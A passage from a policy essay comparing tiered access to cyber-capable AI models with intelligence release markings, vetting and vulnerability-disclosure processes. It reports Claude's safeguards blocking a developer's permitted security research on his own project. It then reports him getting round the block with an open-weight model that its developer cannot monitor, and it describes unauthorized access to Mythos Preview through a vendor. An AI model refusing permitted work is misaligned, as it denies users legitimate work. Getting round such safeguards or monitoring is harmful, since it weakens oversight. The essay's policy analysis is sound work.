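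Anthropic also limits how directly a user can work with the model. Approved organizations may use it on their own systems, but need further approval to serve clients. In a managed service, the security firm's staff run the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The 9/11 Commission used similar reasoning when it advised sharing a useful finding without its source.

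Restrictions on AI models can be too broad, much as documents can be over-classified. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Anthropic's coding tool to look for simple weaknesses in his own project. It found one that a single line of code could fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work, although Anthropic's usage policy allows security research on one's own systems. The developer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU. This is one person's account, and he did not name the Claude model involved. But it shows that a blocked user, unlike most people refused a classified document, can turn to an alternative, in this case a model whose developer can't monitor or stop the work.

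The companies' incentives also differ from those of classifying officials, who don't sell copies of the reports they classify. A company has a commercial reason to approve more customers, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Since the June export order, a company also has good reason to fear the consequences of a jailbreak, so it could approve too many customers or too few.

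### Promote, manage or deny by default

Policy researchers have proposed a more systematic approach. A developer would first rate a model's cyber skills from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state), using its highest score in any area. It would then assess possible users by how securely they could handle the model and how much the rest of society depends on them. Based on these ratings and its own goals, the developer would choose one of three policies. "Promote access" means spreading a lower-risk model widely, and can include publishing its weights. "Manage access" means giving different users different versions. "Deny by default" means reserving the most dangerous models for a few selected defenders.

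The proposal includes an example of managed access with three tiers. Makers of major operating systems might get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security vendors and independent researchers could use it to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else would get a version with safeguards against such dual-use work.

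The weak point is the emphasis on a user's security skills. Hospitals and water utilities are attractive targets but often have few security specialists, so they would tend to rank low. The researchers recognize this and suggest favoring software suppliers and security firms that protect many others. That could also help a small ally, but the ally would depend on whichever firms the developer had chosen.

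### What each scheme grades, and whether country counts

| Scheme | Capability | Safeguards | Purpose | User | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Yes, newer models need a higher tier | Yes | Yes | Individuals limited to Blue | Not offered in some regions |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | No, every tier has the same models | Yes | Yes, the main difference between tiers | Individuals limited to Defense | Can matter |
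| Promote, manage or deny by default | Yes, the starting point | Yes, under managed access | Yes | Yes, by security and importance | Not a criterion |

Neither company has published a ranking of allies. OpenAI says only that Daybreak isn't available in every region, and doesn't name the excluded ones. In October, Anthropic listed reasons it might turn an organization down, including the legal environment the organization worked in and the risk that somebody would divert the model's abilities elsewhere or could compel access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organizations that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By that standard, a contractor to a close ally's intelligence agency might have a harder time getting access than a hospital in a country with no American alliance. The program's December rules omit this list, but Anthropic may still apply it.

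The newest arrangement openly uses country as a criterion for access. On November 30, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2 for approved US public-sector teams in a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate. This is the first cloud region where approved customers can use Mythos on work subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on military technology. An order from the supplier state, such as the export order that shut out ENISA in June, overrides any company's tiers.

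### Where the comparison with documents fails

A model's output, unlike the contents of a report, depends on the request, and the damage the model can do depends on what it is connected to. A model given only a program's source code can describe a flaw, but with network access it can also use the flaw to break in. Anthropic partly accounts for this by requiring organizations with Red Team Access to control their outbound network connections, but a tier that specified only the model would not account for what it is connected to.

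The number of attempts also matters. Claude Mythos Preview had a 30% success rate on one of AISI's ranges. If every run had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n runs would be 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or 83% for five runs and 97% for ten. Real attempts would not be independent, because a defender who noticed the first might block the rest, but a model that usually fails can still be dangerous to a victim who is not watching. Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users do not limit the number of runs. A strict limit on runs would also hurt defenders, who can find more flaws by searching their own code repeatedly.

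A series of harmless-looking requests can add up to an attack, and a filter that judges each request separately can miss the larger plan. American classification rules have long similarly allowed a collection of unclassified facts to be classified if together they reveal something new. An agency can't control what a reader does with the facts in a document it has handed over, but a model's host can review the whole record of requests and refuse the next one. The host could therefore enforce need-to-know better than the agency, if it can tell what the user is working on.

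Tiers for models also go out of date much faster than classifications of information. Under Executive Order 13526, a classifying official who can't set an earlier date normally marks information for declassification after ten years, or up to 25 if it is sensitive enough. Open models catch up with closed ones within months, after which withholding the older closed model from an ally protects very little. The promote, manage or deny proposal allows for this by suggesting that developers promote access to a model when open ones already match it.

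Anthropic makes each new model available in all its tiers, so a team it approved in October for Mythos 5.1 became eligible in November for the considerably stronger Mythos 5.2 without changing tiers. OpenAI makes Blue users wait. It says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for that tier, but for now a defender who wants fewer refusals must use a less capable model or qualify for Red.

There is also no equivalent of NATO's conversion table for these tiers. Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Blue cover much the same work, including malware analysis and incident response, but Defense Access loosens the safeguards on Anthropic's newest Mythos model, while Blue does not do so for OpenAI's newest Astra. Two allied agencies could therefore both have "defensive access" and be able to do quite different things with it. To compare their access, they would need to know the model version, safeguards,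 permitted tools and date.

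## Release markings and the originator's control

Two allied agencies with the same access to a model may still be unable to show each other what they found with it. Governments that share secrets control this kind of sharing with release markings and with originator control, which requires a recipient to ask the producer before passing an item on. They could apply the same rules to flaws that a model finds. Officials have sometimes used these rules to withhold too much intelligence, and at other times have lost control of the intelligence they shared.

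### NOFORN, REL TO and ORCON

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American intelligence agencies, keeps the list of markings they may use, and its *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016) gives the rules for each. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", bars release to any foreign government, organization or person unless the originator gives permission. REL TO allows release to the countries listed after it. A paper marked SECRET//REL TO USA, AUS, GBR can be released to Australia and Britain but is treated as NOFORN for every other country.

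ORCON, short for "originator controlled", generally requires recipients to get the originator's advance permission before sending a report beyond its approved distribution, even to another American agency. Originators can combine ORCON with NOFORN or REL TO.

ODNI also distinguishes release, in which the ally keeps a copy, from disclosure, in which an official shows or tells the ally something without leaving a copy. The marking DISPLAY ONLY permits disclosure to the countries it names. By these definitions, giving an ally a model's weights would be a release, while hosted access is closer to a disclosure.

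Analysts often reuse classified material that carries no release marking. If the material dates from June 28, 2010 or later and has no other restriction on its distribution, a disclosure official may decide whether allies can see it. If it is older, or carries a control such as ORCON, the analyst must mark it NOFORN unless the originating agency has approved its release. The same rule applies to unmarked information from a foreign government. A British report could therefore go into an American product that British officers may not read, because nobody had recorded Britain's wishes.

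### Who can approve a release

Each agency appoints foreign disclosure officers, who approve or refuse requests to share intelligence with other governments. They work under Intelligence Community Directive 403, ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*. An officer should normally answer a routine request within seven working days and must give written reasons for a refusal. The requester can then propose different wording, and the originator must help look for a version it can accept. The Director of National Intelligence settles disputes that the agencies can't resolve themselves.

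Only government officials may hold this authority. The recipients are normally governments or international organizations, and a private foreign company with no tie to a state qualifies only if the director makes an exception. Access to AI models has worked differently in 2026, with Anthropic itself choosing many of the foreign users, most of them companies.

ODNI issued the directive in March 2013 but did not publish it until October 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (2015). For those two and a half years, allies were in roughly the same position as they are now with the unpublished American framework for AI models.

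ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* sets out the tests an officer applies. Sharing must fit American policy and bring the United States an identifiable benefit, such as support for an alliance or information of similar value in return. The recipient must be able and willing to protect the material about as well as the United States does, keep it from other parties, and use it only for the stated purpose. Under the directive, officials may share intelligence in exceptional cases with a recipient whose protection is probably inadequate, if the expected benefit outweighs the likely damage from a leak.

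One restriction would be awkward for cyber defense. Officials generally need the director's approval to share intelligence about the recipient's own country, unless the recipient asked for it, agreed to it or helped produce it, or the benefit to the United States is clear and overriding. This makes sense for an intercepted call between two of an ally's ministers, but it could also delay a warning that the ally's tax office has a serious flaw in its network. An ally could avoid the problem by asking in advance for any such finding.

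Classified military information falls under a separate National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1), whose criteria the Pentagon published in Directive 5230.11 in 1992. A release must serve American military objectives and foreign policy toward the recipient, and its benefit to the United States must at least equal the value of the information. The recipient must give the information substantially the same protection, and officials may release only what the purpose requires. The policy divides military information into eight categories and sets the highest classification level each country can receive in each category. Equipment and the knowledge of how to manufacture it are separate categories, so an ally cleared to operate a radar isn't automatically cleared to learn how to build one.

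### The 1946 agreement and the third-party rule

Britain and the United States set the pattern for sharing among the Five Eyes in March 1946, when they signed a secret agreement on communications intelligence, now called UKUSA. They extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). Each side promised to give the other its communications intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine", as quoted in Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*.

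The outline of the November 1945 draft, NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), already has separate clauses for products and methods. Under the signed text, a party could withhold a product, such as a decrypted message, only if the other agreed, but it could withhold a method by giving notice that its special interests required doing so. Even these two allies shared intelligence more freely than the methods used to obtain it. By analogy, a supplier might by default share the flaws a model finds, but decide case by case whether to share the model itself.

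Under the agreement's clause on third parties, neither side could deal with another country on communications intelligence until the other side had agreed, and neither could reveal that the agreement existed. The British dominions, including Canada and Australia, did not sign but did not count as third parties.

Later agreements turned this into a general third-party rule, a form of originator control between states. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) reproduces two versions of the rule from a 1961 US-British security agreement. In the fuller version, the recipient promises not to give the information to "a third Government" without approval, to protect it to substantially the same degree, to respect private rights such as patents, and not to use it "for other than the purpose given". For software flaws, the promise about purpose may matter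 most, because a government that receives details of a flaw to protect its own hospitals could also use them to break into another country's hospital systems.

Some governments have counted their own oversight bodies as a "third party". Privacy International objects that a parliamentary committee or watchdog then needs a foreign agency's consent to examine what its own country's intelligence service has received, and is unlikely to get it. A partner's regulator could likewise be unable to ask how the partner had used a model's findings.

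### Combining several sources

Most intelligence products draw on several sources with different markings. Suppose R₁, R₂ and so on are the sets of countries that may receive each source. A product that mixes n sources may go only to

R(product) = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ,

the countries common to every list. Say an American analyst is writing a warning about a flaw in power-grid software and has three sources.

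| Source | Marking | Countries besides the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Technical description of the flaw | REL TO USA, AUS, GBR, JPN | Australia, Britain, Japan |
| Intercepted message from hackers who plan to use it | REL TO USA, AUS, CAN, GBR, NZL | Australia, Canada, Britain, New Zealand |
| Malware sample supplied by the Netherlands | REL TO USA, GBR, NLD | Britain, Netherlands |
| Warning that combines all three | REL TO USA, GBR | Britain |

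Six allies may each see some of the material, but only Britain may see the whole warning. The Netherlands can't read it, even though it relies on a Dutch sample. If the analyst adds a fourth source marked REL TO USA, JPN, no foreign country appears on all four lists and the warning becomes NOFORN. Adding a source can shorten the list of countries allowed to see a warning but never lengthen it, so the best-supported warning may reach the fewest allies.

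The analyst can limit the damage by marking each paragraph separately and keeping the sources apart. Japan could then receive the paragraph describing the flaw if an official takes the time to extract it. ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013) requires these paragraph markings and directs originators to choose the least restrictive appropriate control. It also requires a marking to follow the information into any new document unless the originator consents to a change.

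### Tearlines

A better solution is to write a second version of the report from the start, giving the substance without revealing the source or method. Intelligence officers call this version a tearline because, in paper reports, it sat below a line where the recipient's copy could be torn off. A report might describe a tapped phone call in which a named official discussed an attack on a port, while the tearline would warn only that an attack on the port was likely that week.

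ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* normally requires an agency that issues an ORCON report about a threat to include a tearline. The tearline's facts and judgments must be consistent with the full report. Other agencies can request a tearline where none exists and suggest wording, but the originator must approve it.

Routine requests should get an answer within seven calendar days. The 24-hour deadline for urgent requests applies when an imminent threat faces Americans or the United States, including its critical infrastructure. A request on behalf of a threatened Dutch port would not obviously qualify. ODNI has separate criteria for emergency foreign disclosure and release, but an ally can't invoke them for a danger it doesn't know about.

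### When markings failed

In Iraq, British and Australian officers worked in coalition headquarters beside Americans who kept many of their plans on SIPRNET, a US military network for information classified up to Secret. Foreigners generally couldn't use it. American staff also marked documents NOFORN out of habit, and allied officers complained that they couldn't see material for operations they were helping to run. In a May 2005 memo to staff, the Pentagon acknowledged that incorrect use of NOFORN had impeded sharing with allies and coalition partners.

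The habit fits the incentives the 9/11 Commission had criticized. But correct markings would not have been enough, because British officers still couldn't read a document marked REL TO GBR if it sat on a network they couldn't access.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police made the opposite mistake with Maher Arar, a Syrian-born Canadian telecommunications engineer. In 2001 and 2002 it gave American agencies the files of a terrorism investigation in which Arar was a marginal figure. Officers had wrongly described him to the Americans as an Islamic extremist suspected of links to al-Qaeda. They also ignored their own policy by sending the files without caveats, the written conditions that limit how a recipient may use or pass on information.

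American officials detained Arar in New York in September 2002 while he was changing planes. After 12 days they sent him to Syria, where he was held for about a year and tortured. Justice Dennis O'Connor, who led the Canadian inquiry, reported in 2006 that there was no evidence Arar had committed an offense and that the Americans had very likely relied on Canadian information. Caveats might not have saved him, but with them, American officials would have had to ask Canada first or knowingly break the conditions. A request would have given someone a chance to correct the file.

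Binyam Mohamed's case shows that originator control has limits even when the recipient's government tries to honor it. Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, was in American custody at Guantánamo Bay when his lawyers asked an English court for documents to support his defense. The judges wrote seven short paragraphs summarizing what American officials had told British intelligence about his treatment. David Miliband, the foreign secretary, fought to keep them secret, arguing that publication would break originator control, on which American intelligence sharing depended.

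The Court of Appeal ordered publication in February 2010. By then an American judge had publicly accepted Mohamed's account of torture, so the British judges had much less to keep secret. The White House said it was deeply disappointed by the ruling. The Justice and Security Act 2013 later restricted the courts' power to order this kind of disclosure. The dispute had set two reasonable principles against each other, that originators need to know their partners will keep secrets and that a government shouldn't be able to hide torture by classifying the evidence.

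An agency's promise to a supplier of AI models may not bind the courts of the agency's country. The United States has the same problem at home. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns companies that software flaws they report to the country's new clearinghouse could become public in litigation if someone subpoenas the data.

### Marking what a model produces

A model that searches software for flaws can give its user a description of a flaw, a working exploit, a patch and a log of the session. American-style markings for these outputs might look like this.

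| Output | Danger if it spreads | Possible marking | Version for wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of an unpatched flaw | A skilled attacker can write an exploit | REL TO the allies that run the software, with ORCON until a patch is out | The product's name and a temporary workaround |
| Working exploit | An attacker can use it at once | NOFORN, or ORCON with a very short REL TO list | A tool that checks whether a system is vulnerable |
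| Patch | Attackers can study it to locate the flaw | None once the maker publishes it | The patch itself |
| Log of a partner's session | It lists the partner's weaknesses | No onward release without the partner's consent | The number of flaws found and fixed |

An intelligence tearline removes the source of a report and keeps the substance. In a report on a software flaw, the substance is the dangerous part, and the source is often no secret, since everyone knows that Mythos and Astra find flaws. A tearline for a flaw would therefore leave out how to exploit it and keep whatever the reader needs for protection. A patch does this well, and so can a detection rule, which lists the signs of an attack that security software should look for in network traffic or files.

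Neither a patch nor a detection rule is completely safe to share. An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch, see which lines changed, and work backward to the flaw, and AI models make this quicker. A detection rule that flags login requests with usernames longer than 500 characters strongly hints at where the flaw is. For an especially serious flaw, the first tearline might only tell administrators to switch off a feature until the patch is ready.

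It is also unclear who the originator would be. A report's originator is the agency that wrote it, but a flaw's could be the partner that supplied the code and made the request, the developer that trained the model, or the state that hosts it. If the code belongs to the partner, the partner has the best claim, because it suffers most from a leak. The log should then count as the partner's information, and the 1961 promise about purpose would bar the host government from using the log to spy on the partner. A partner would want the same promise from the developer. A flaw in a commercial product is harder to assign, because the maker has to know about it before anyone can fix it properly, whatever the governments prefer.

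Cybersecurity teams use a simpler marking system, the Traffic Light Protocol. TLP:RED limits information to the named recipients, TLP:AMBER lets them share it within their organization and with clients who need it, TLP:GREEN allows sharing with the wider security community, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. The labels don't specify countries and have no legal force of their own, but a hospital or power company is far more likely to understand them than REL TO. A host could automatically attach both kinds of marking to everything a model produces. ODNI's 2013 directive already tells agencies to build systems that reject intelligence without proper markings.

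A marking can't stop someone else from finding the same software flaw. The agencies that signed UKUSA could require silence about a secret even after it appeared in the press, according to the NSA's copy of the 1946 appendices. That made some sense for codebreaking, because an enemy could still learn something from official confirmation. Once a flaw is public, silence only keeps defenders from discussing the repair, so its marking should lapse when the patch comes out.

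### Who learns of a flaw first

A government that finds a zero-day can tell the maker, so that everyone gets a patch, or keep the flaw secret and use it for espionage. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. An agency that finds a flaw nobody has made public submits it to the others with a recommendation, and they normally have five business days to object. A board drawn from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the CIA, handles disagreements. The NSA runs the secretariat.

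The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence against how widely people use the product and how much harm an attacker could do. It also considers relations with other countries. Besides full disclosure and secrecy, it can circulate a workaround without describing the flaw, or tell allied governments about the flaw at a classified level. The charter therefore already allows something like a tearline and a REL TO release, though it gives no ally a right to either.

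Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws in 2018. GCHQ starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest, and senior officials of the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, lead the main reviews. But GCHQ doesn't normally review a flaw shared by an overseas partner that has put it through a similar process. Under the American charter, an agreement with a foreign partner can likewise restrict what the United States discloses. If the NSA decides to keep a flaw secret and shares it with GCHQ, British hospitals may stay exposed without any British official having weighed the risk.

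Both processes also date from a time when fewer flaws were being found. The US government disclosed 39 through its process in fiscal year 2023 and did not publish how many it kept secret. Mythos Preview alone found thousands of serious flaws, far more than a committee could debate one at a time. Most never reach the committee, because the process covers only flaws that the government finds or acquires, and a company that finds one with its own model can report it directly to the software's maker.

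The clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is meant for this larger volume. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), it is to coordinate searches for flaws so that participants don't interfere with each other, find and confirm flaws, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. The order gave the Treasury until July 2 to establish it, with help from the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily, but the order gives allied governments no role.

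A clearinghouse of this kind would hold a list of many flaws that vendors had not yet patched. Its managers would need rules for when to tell allies about the flaws and for what the NSA, which also spies on foreign networks, may do with the list in the meantime.

### The supplier's head start

The executive order's 30-day window and the request to hold new models back from British testers both put American agencies first. There is a reasonable case for this, since each new recipient adds people and computers from which a flaw could leak, and a leak before American agencies have patched would hurt the United States, which supplied the model. Allies also benefit when American networks are repaired early, because they depend on them for intelligence and military support. A supplier that gets no head start may also share less.

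The counterargument is that allies largely run the same operating systems, browsers and network equipment as the United States. A flaw in one of these products is as dangerous to them as it is to the United States, and attackers can target whichever country is slower to fix it. Allied networks also hold American secrets, so giving the United States a head start leaves some of those secrets exposed.

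The harm from a delay depends mainly on how soon attackers find the same flaws. Suppose an American agency gets a model on day 0 and an ally gets it on day 30. On day 3 the agency finds a flaw in a mail server that both governments use. The server's maker finishes a patch on day 12, the agency installs it by day 14, and the ally needs five days to install any patch it receives. If attackers have a 1% chance of finding the flaw each day, their chance of finding it within d days is 1 − 0.99ᵈ.

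| When the ally gets the patch | Ally protected | Days exposed after discovery | Chance that attackers find the flaw in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 12, as soon as it is ready | Day 17 | 14 | 13.1% |
| Day 14, once the agency is protected | Day 19 | 16 | 14.9% |
| Day 30, together with the model | Day 35 | 32 | 27.5% |

The American agency is exposed for 11 days, with a risk of 10.5%. Withholding the patch from the ally until the agency has installed it adds less than two percentage points to the ally's risk, which seems justified to protect the supplier. Withholding it until day 30 adds more than 14 points and does not protect the agency any further, since the agency has been safe from this flaw since day 14. An ally that waited 90 days, about as long as ENISA waited for Mythos 5, and received no patch in the meantime would face a 60% risk.

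The 1% figure is an assumption, and if it is too high, the argument for a head start is much stronger. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. At that rate, the chance that an outsider discovers a given flaw during even the 32-day delay is only about 0.5%. But they studied flaws that human specialists had found. Two people who use similar models to search the same code are more likely to find the same flaws, and in Anthropic's tests after the June export order, even weaker models found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. The true rate is probably well above RAND's, but nobody outside the developers and intelligence agencies has the data to estimate it properly.

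The example also leaves out that attackers can start working backward from the patch once the maker publishes it, so the ally's five days of installation may be its most dangerous. Giving allied governments a few days' confidential notice before publication would help, though it would somewhat raise the risk of a leak. In practice, a maker with customers in many countries would find it hard to patch American mail servers on day 14 and keep the patch from everyone else until day 30.

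A patch helps only with software that both countries use. Allies have tax systems, hospital record systems and military software that they wrote themselves, and no American agency will search these for flaws during its head start unless someone asks. A supplier that wants to keep the model to itself for 30 days could offer to run it on an ally's most important code in the meantime and share the findings with that ally alone.

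## Vetting partner states, organizations and people

A supplier that lets an ally use its secrets or models trusts a government, an organization and the people who work there. States that share classified information vet all three, but leave much of the vetting to the ally.

### The state signs an agreement

In a general security agreement, two governments promise to protect each other's classified information. *International security requirements*, the American rule for defense contractors in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the usual terms. These match the 1961 US-British promises about protection, use and third parties. Signing does not oblige either government to share anything. The United States does not publish a list of the countries that have signed, because some want their participation kept confidential.

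Canada's agreement with Japan, which took effect on January 15, 2026, is more detailed. Under the text published by the Government of Canada (2026), each country must name an authority to oversee the agreement, keep a register of people with clearances, track where the other's secrets are, and report any change in its laws that would affect how those secrets are protected. But the protections apply only where they are consistent with the recipient's own law, so Canada might not be in breach if a Canadian court ordered disclosure, as the English court did for Binyam Mohamed.

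The supplier usually also wants to check the ally's security directly. The United States examines a country's security system before signing an agreement. Outlook India's *Open Sesame?* lists terms that apply after signing. Each party must report any actual or possible compromise and let the other's security experts visit for consultations. NATO members have a joint agreement because they needed "a general framework for security standards and procedures" (NATO, 1999), and the alliance's Office of Security inspects how each member applies it. Inspectors can assess locks, registers and procedures, but they will rarely discover that a particular official is a spy.

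These agreements usually stay in force until one side ends them. The United States and the Netherlands signed theirs in 1960. In 1990 they kept it but replaced their procedures for classified work by companies, according to the US Department of Defense and Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* (1990).

New agreements to protect shared classified information can take a long time to come into force. Canada and Ukraine signed one in December 2024, but it took effect only in April 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Agreement between Canada and Ukraine on the Mutual Protection of Classified Information*. Anthropic released four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026, so a government that starts negotiating when it wants a particular model may not have an agreement until several newer models have been released. Hosted access to an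 unclassified commercial model does not require such an agreement, which helps explain how Anthropic could add companies in more than 15 countries after several weeks of preparation. An ally would probably need an agreement to receive classified findings or the weights of a model that the supplier state had classified.

### The organization opens its premises and networks

An American company needs a government agency or an already cleared company to sponsor it for a facility clearance, the permission to work with classified information. Investigators then clear its senior managers, check how it would store classified material, and look at who owns it and whether a foreign owner could influence it. Each computer network needs its own authorization, which typically lasts up to three years. The facility clearance has no fixed end date, but inspectors return periodically, and the government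 can suspend it if, for example, a foreign buyer takes over the company.

An American contractor that wants to hire a foreign company for classified work relies on that company's own government to vet it. According to the *FAQs* of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at American contractors, the contractor must have the agency verify the foreign company's clearance and its storage for classified material before awarding the work. The contract repeats the main promises of the security agreement. The foreign company must report any loss promptly, put the same terms into its own subcontracts, and get written American consent before bringing in a firm from a third country.

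### The person gets a clearance

People normally get clearances from their own government, which has the best access to their police, tax and court records. It checks their identity, criminal history, debts and foreign ties. For the highest levels, investigators also interview applicants and people who know them. Canada repeats the process every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. Britain renews Developed Vetting, the clearance for regular access to Top Secret material, at least every seven years. The United States has largely replaced these periodic reviews with continuous vetting, in which automated systems check criminal, financial and other records for new entries.

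The agreement between Canada and Japan also applies the need-to-know rule, so neither rank nor a clearance alone entitles anyone to the other country's secrets.

Governments can also vouch for citizens who work abroad. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, a citizen of a NATO country who works for a cleared American company may see NATO secrets if the person's own government supplies a certificate and the access is limited to a specific contract. The United States therefore already has a way to let foreign nationals on its soil handle some secrets by relying on another government's checks.

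| Layer | What the check covers | Renewal | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Laws, security authority, handling of secrets | Usually no end date, with periodic visits | Either government |
| Organization | Owners, managers, premises, networks | Periodic reviews, and often every three years for networks | Its own government or the supplier state |
| Person | Identity, criminal record, debts, foreign ties | Every five to ten years, or continuously | The person's own government, the employer or the supplier state |

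### When an ally's clearance was wrong

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and member of the Communist Party, fled to Britain in 1933. The next year the German consulate in Bristol told the police that he was a communist. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave the report little weight because it came from the Nazi authorities. In 1941 British officials let Fuchs join their atomic bomb project, which badly needed physicists, and he began spying for the Soviet Union that year. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, accepted Britain's assurance that it had checked the scientists it was sending. Fuchs reached Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in August 1944, and in 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

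Fuchs spied for about eight years in all, until American codebreakers' work on old Soviet messages exposed him in 1949. MI5 had mostly vetted people by looking for their names in its own files. The Americans pressed for stricter checks, which became harder to refuse after two British diplomats fled to Moscow in 1951. In 1952 Britain introduced positive vetting for its most sensitive posts, which meant investigating a candidate's life. The Fuchs case also hurt Britain's attempt to regain the nuclear cooperation that Congress had cut off in 1946.

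Herman Simm's case was worse in one respect, because he was in charge of the safeguards. Simm, a police officer in Soviet times, joined independent Estonia's Defense Ministry in 1995, and Russia's foreign intelligence service recruited him that year. He rose to head the ministry's security department, which was responsible for protecting NATO's secrets in Estonia. Estonian vetting did not expose him, and the other allies relied on that vetting when Estonia joined NATO in 2004. An allied inspector checking how well Estonia protected secrets would have had to ask Simm's department.

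Estonian authorities arrested Simm in September 2008, after 13 years of spying, and a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. NATO expelled two Russian diplomats in 2009. Estonia later moved responsibility for NATO secrets from the Defense Ministry to its foreign intelligence service, though not necessarily because of Simm.

Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in July 2007 and offered to sell secrets. His marriage had broken down, and he had been bankrupt in the 1990s. For four and a half years he used a floppy disk and a USB stick to copy secrets from a network that the Five Eyes share, and sent them to Russia for about $3,000 a month. A clearance reflects a person's circumstances when investigators last checked, and Delisle's employers missed both the change in him and the copying. The Canadian Press later reported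 that Canada's intelligence service had watched him for months without telling the police, who learned of him from the FBI.

The police arrested Delisle in January 2012, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. In 2014 Canada made credit checks a standard part of screening government staff and introduced polygraph tests for some sensitive posts. The polygraphs may not help much, since Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two of them during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow.

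The Ames case also weakens the argument for having the United States clear its allies' staff itself. American investigators would have fewer records to work with abroad, and their results at home have not been clearly better than those of allies. A supplier can reduce the risk more by limiting how much any one cleared person can access.

### Checking who uses a model

AI companies mostly vet organizations and people, and have no equivalent of the security agreement between states. Since June 1, OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive cyber models to use a phishing-resistant login, which protects against fake websites that trick people into entering their passwords. This kind of login typically replaces the password with a cryptographic key on the user's phone or a small hardware device, which responds only to the real site. An organization can instead formally declare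 that its staff already log in this way.

An organization can attest to its own security quickly and cheaply, which suits a hospital that couldn't afford a facility fit for Top Secret documents. But governments don't accept a defense contractor's word for its own security, and developers probably shouldn't accept an applicant's word for a tier that lets users rehearse attacks on power grids. The hospital's national cyber agency could inspect its systems and vouch for it, much as governments vouch for cleared companies.

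OpenAI expects to widen access as it becomes more confident about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized. A secure login helps establish who the user is, but gives the developer little information about the target or the authorization. A secure login would not have stopped Delisle, who was an authorized user of the network he stole from.

### The unauthorized users of April 2026

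Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it regularly since the day of the announcement. The report relied on documents and an unnamed source. Someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped the group get in. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that the problem extended beyond them.

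*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarized Bloomberg's findings two days later, when the group still had access but reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks. The reports describe people using the model, not obtaining its weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline. David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Lindner also said that China must already have broken in, but the only evidence he offered was how easily this group had done so.

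His point about numbers is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that each authorized user has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one of n users does so is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, or 26% for 3,000 users. Halving each person's risk through better vetting would reduce this to 14%, while cutting the group to 75 people would reduce it to less than 1%. But if 200 organizations each had 75 users, Anthropic's cap for Red Team Access, there would be 15,000 users and a 78% chance that at least one would let an outsider in. For any small risk per person, the number of users matters about as much as the quality of the vetting, and a developer can control the number more easily.

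The contractor worked for Anthropic, so stricter checks on Glasswing's members would not have helped. A developer therefore has to vet its suppliers as carefully as its customers. It could copy the US rules for classified contracts, which hold every subcontractor to the same security terms and require prompt reporting of suspected compromises.

### Why nationality is hard to check online

The June export order used a much simpler test and barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in Dawn. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the order stretched laws about transferring technology to cover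 merely using a model.

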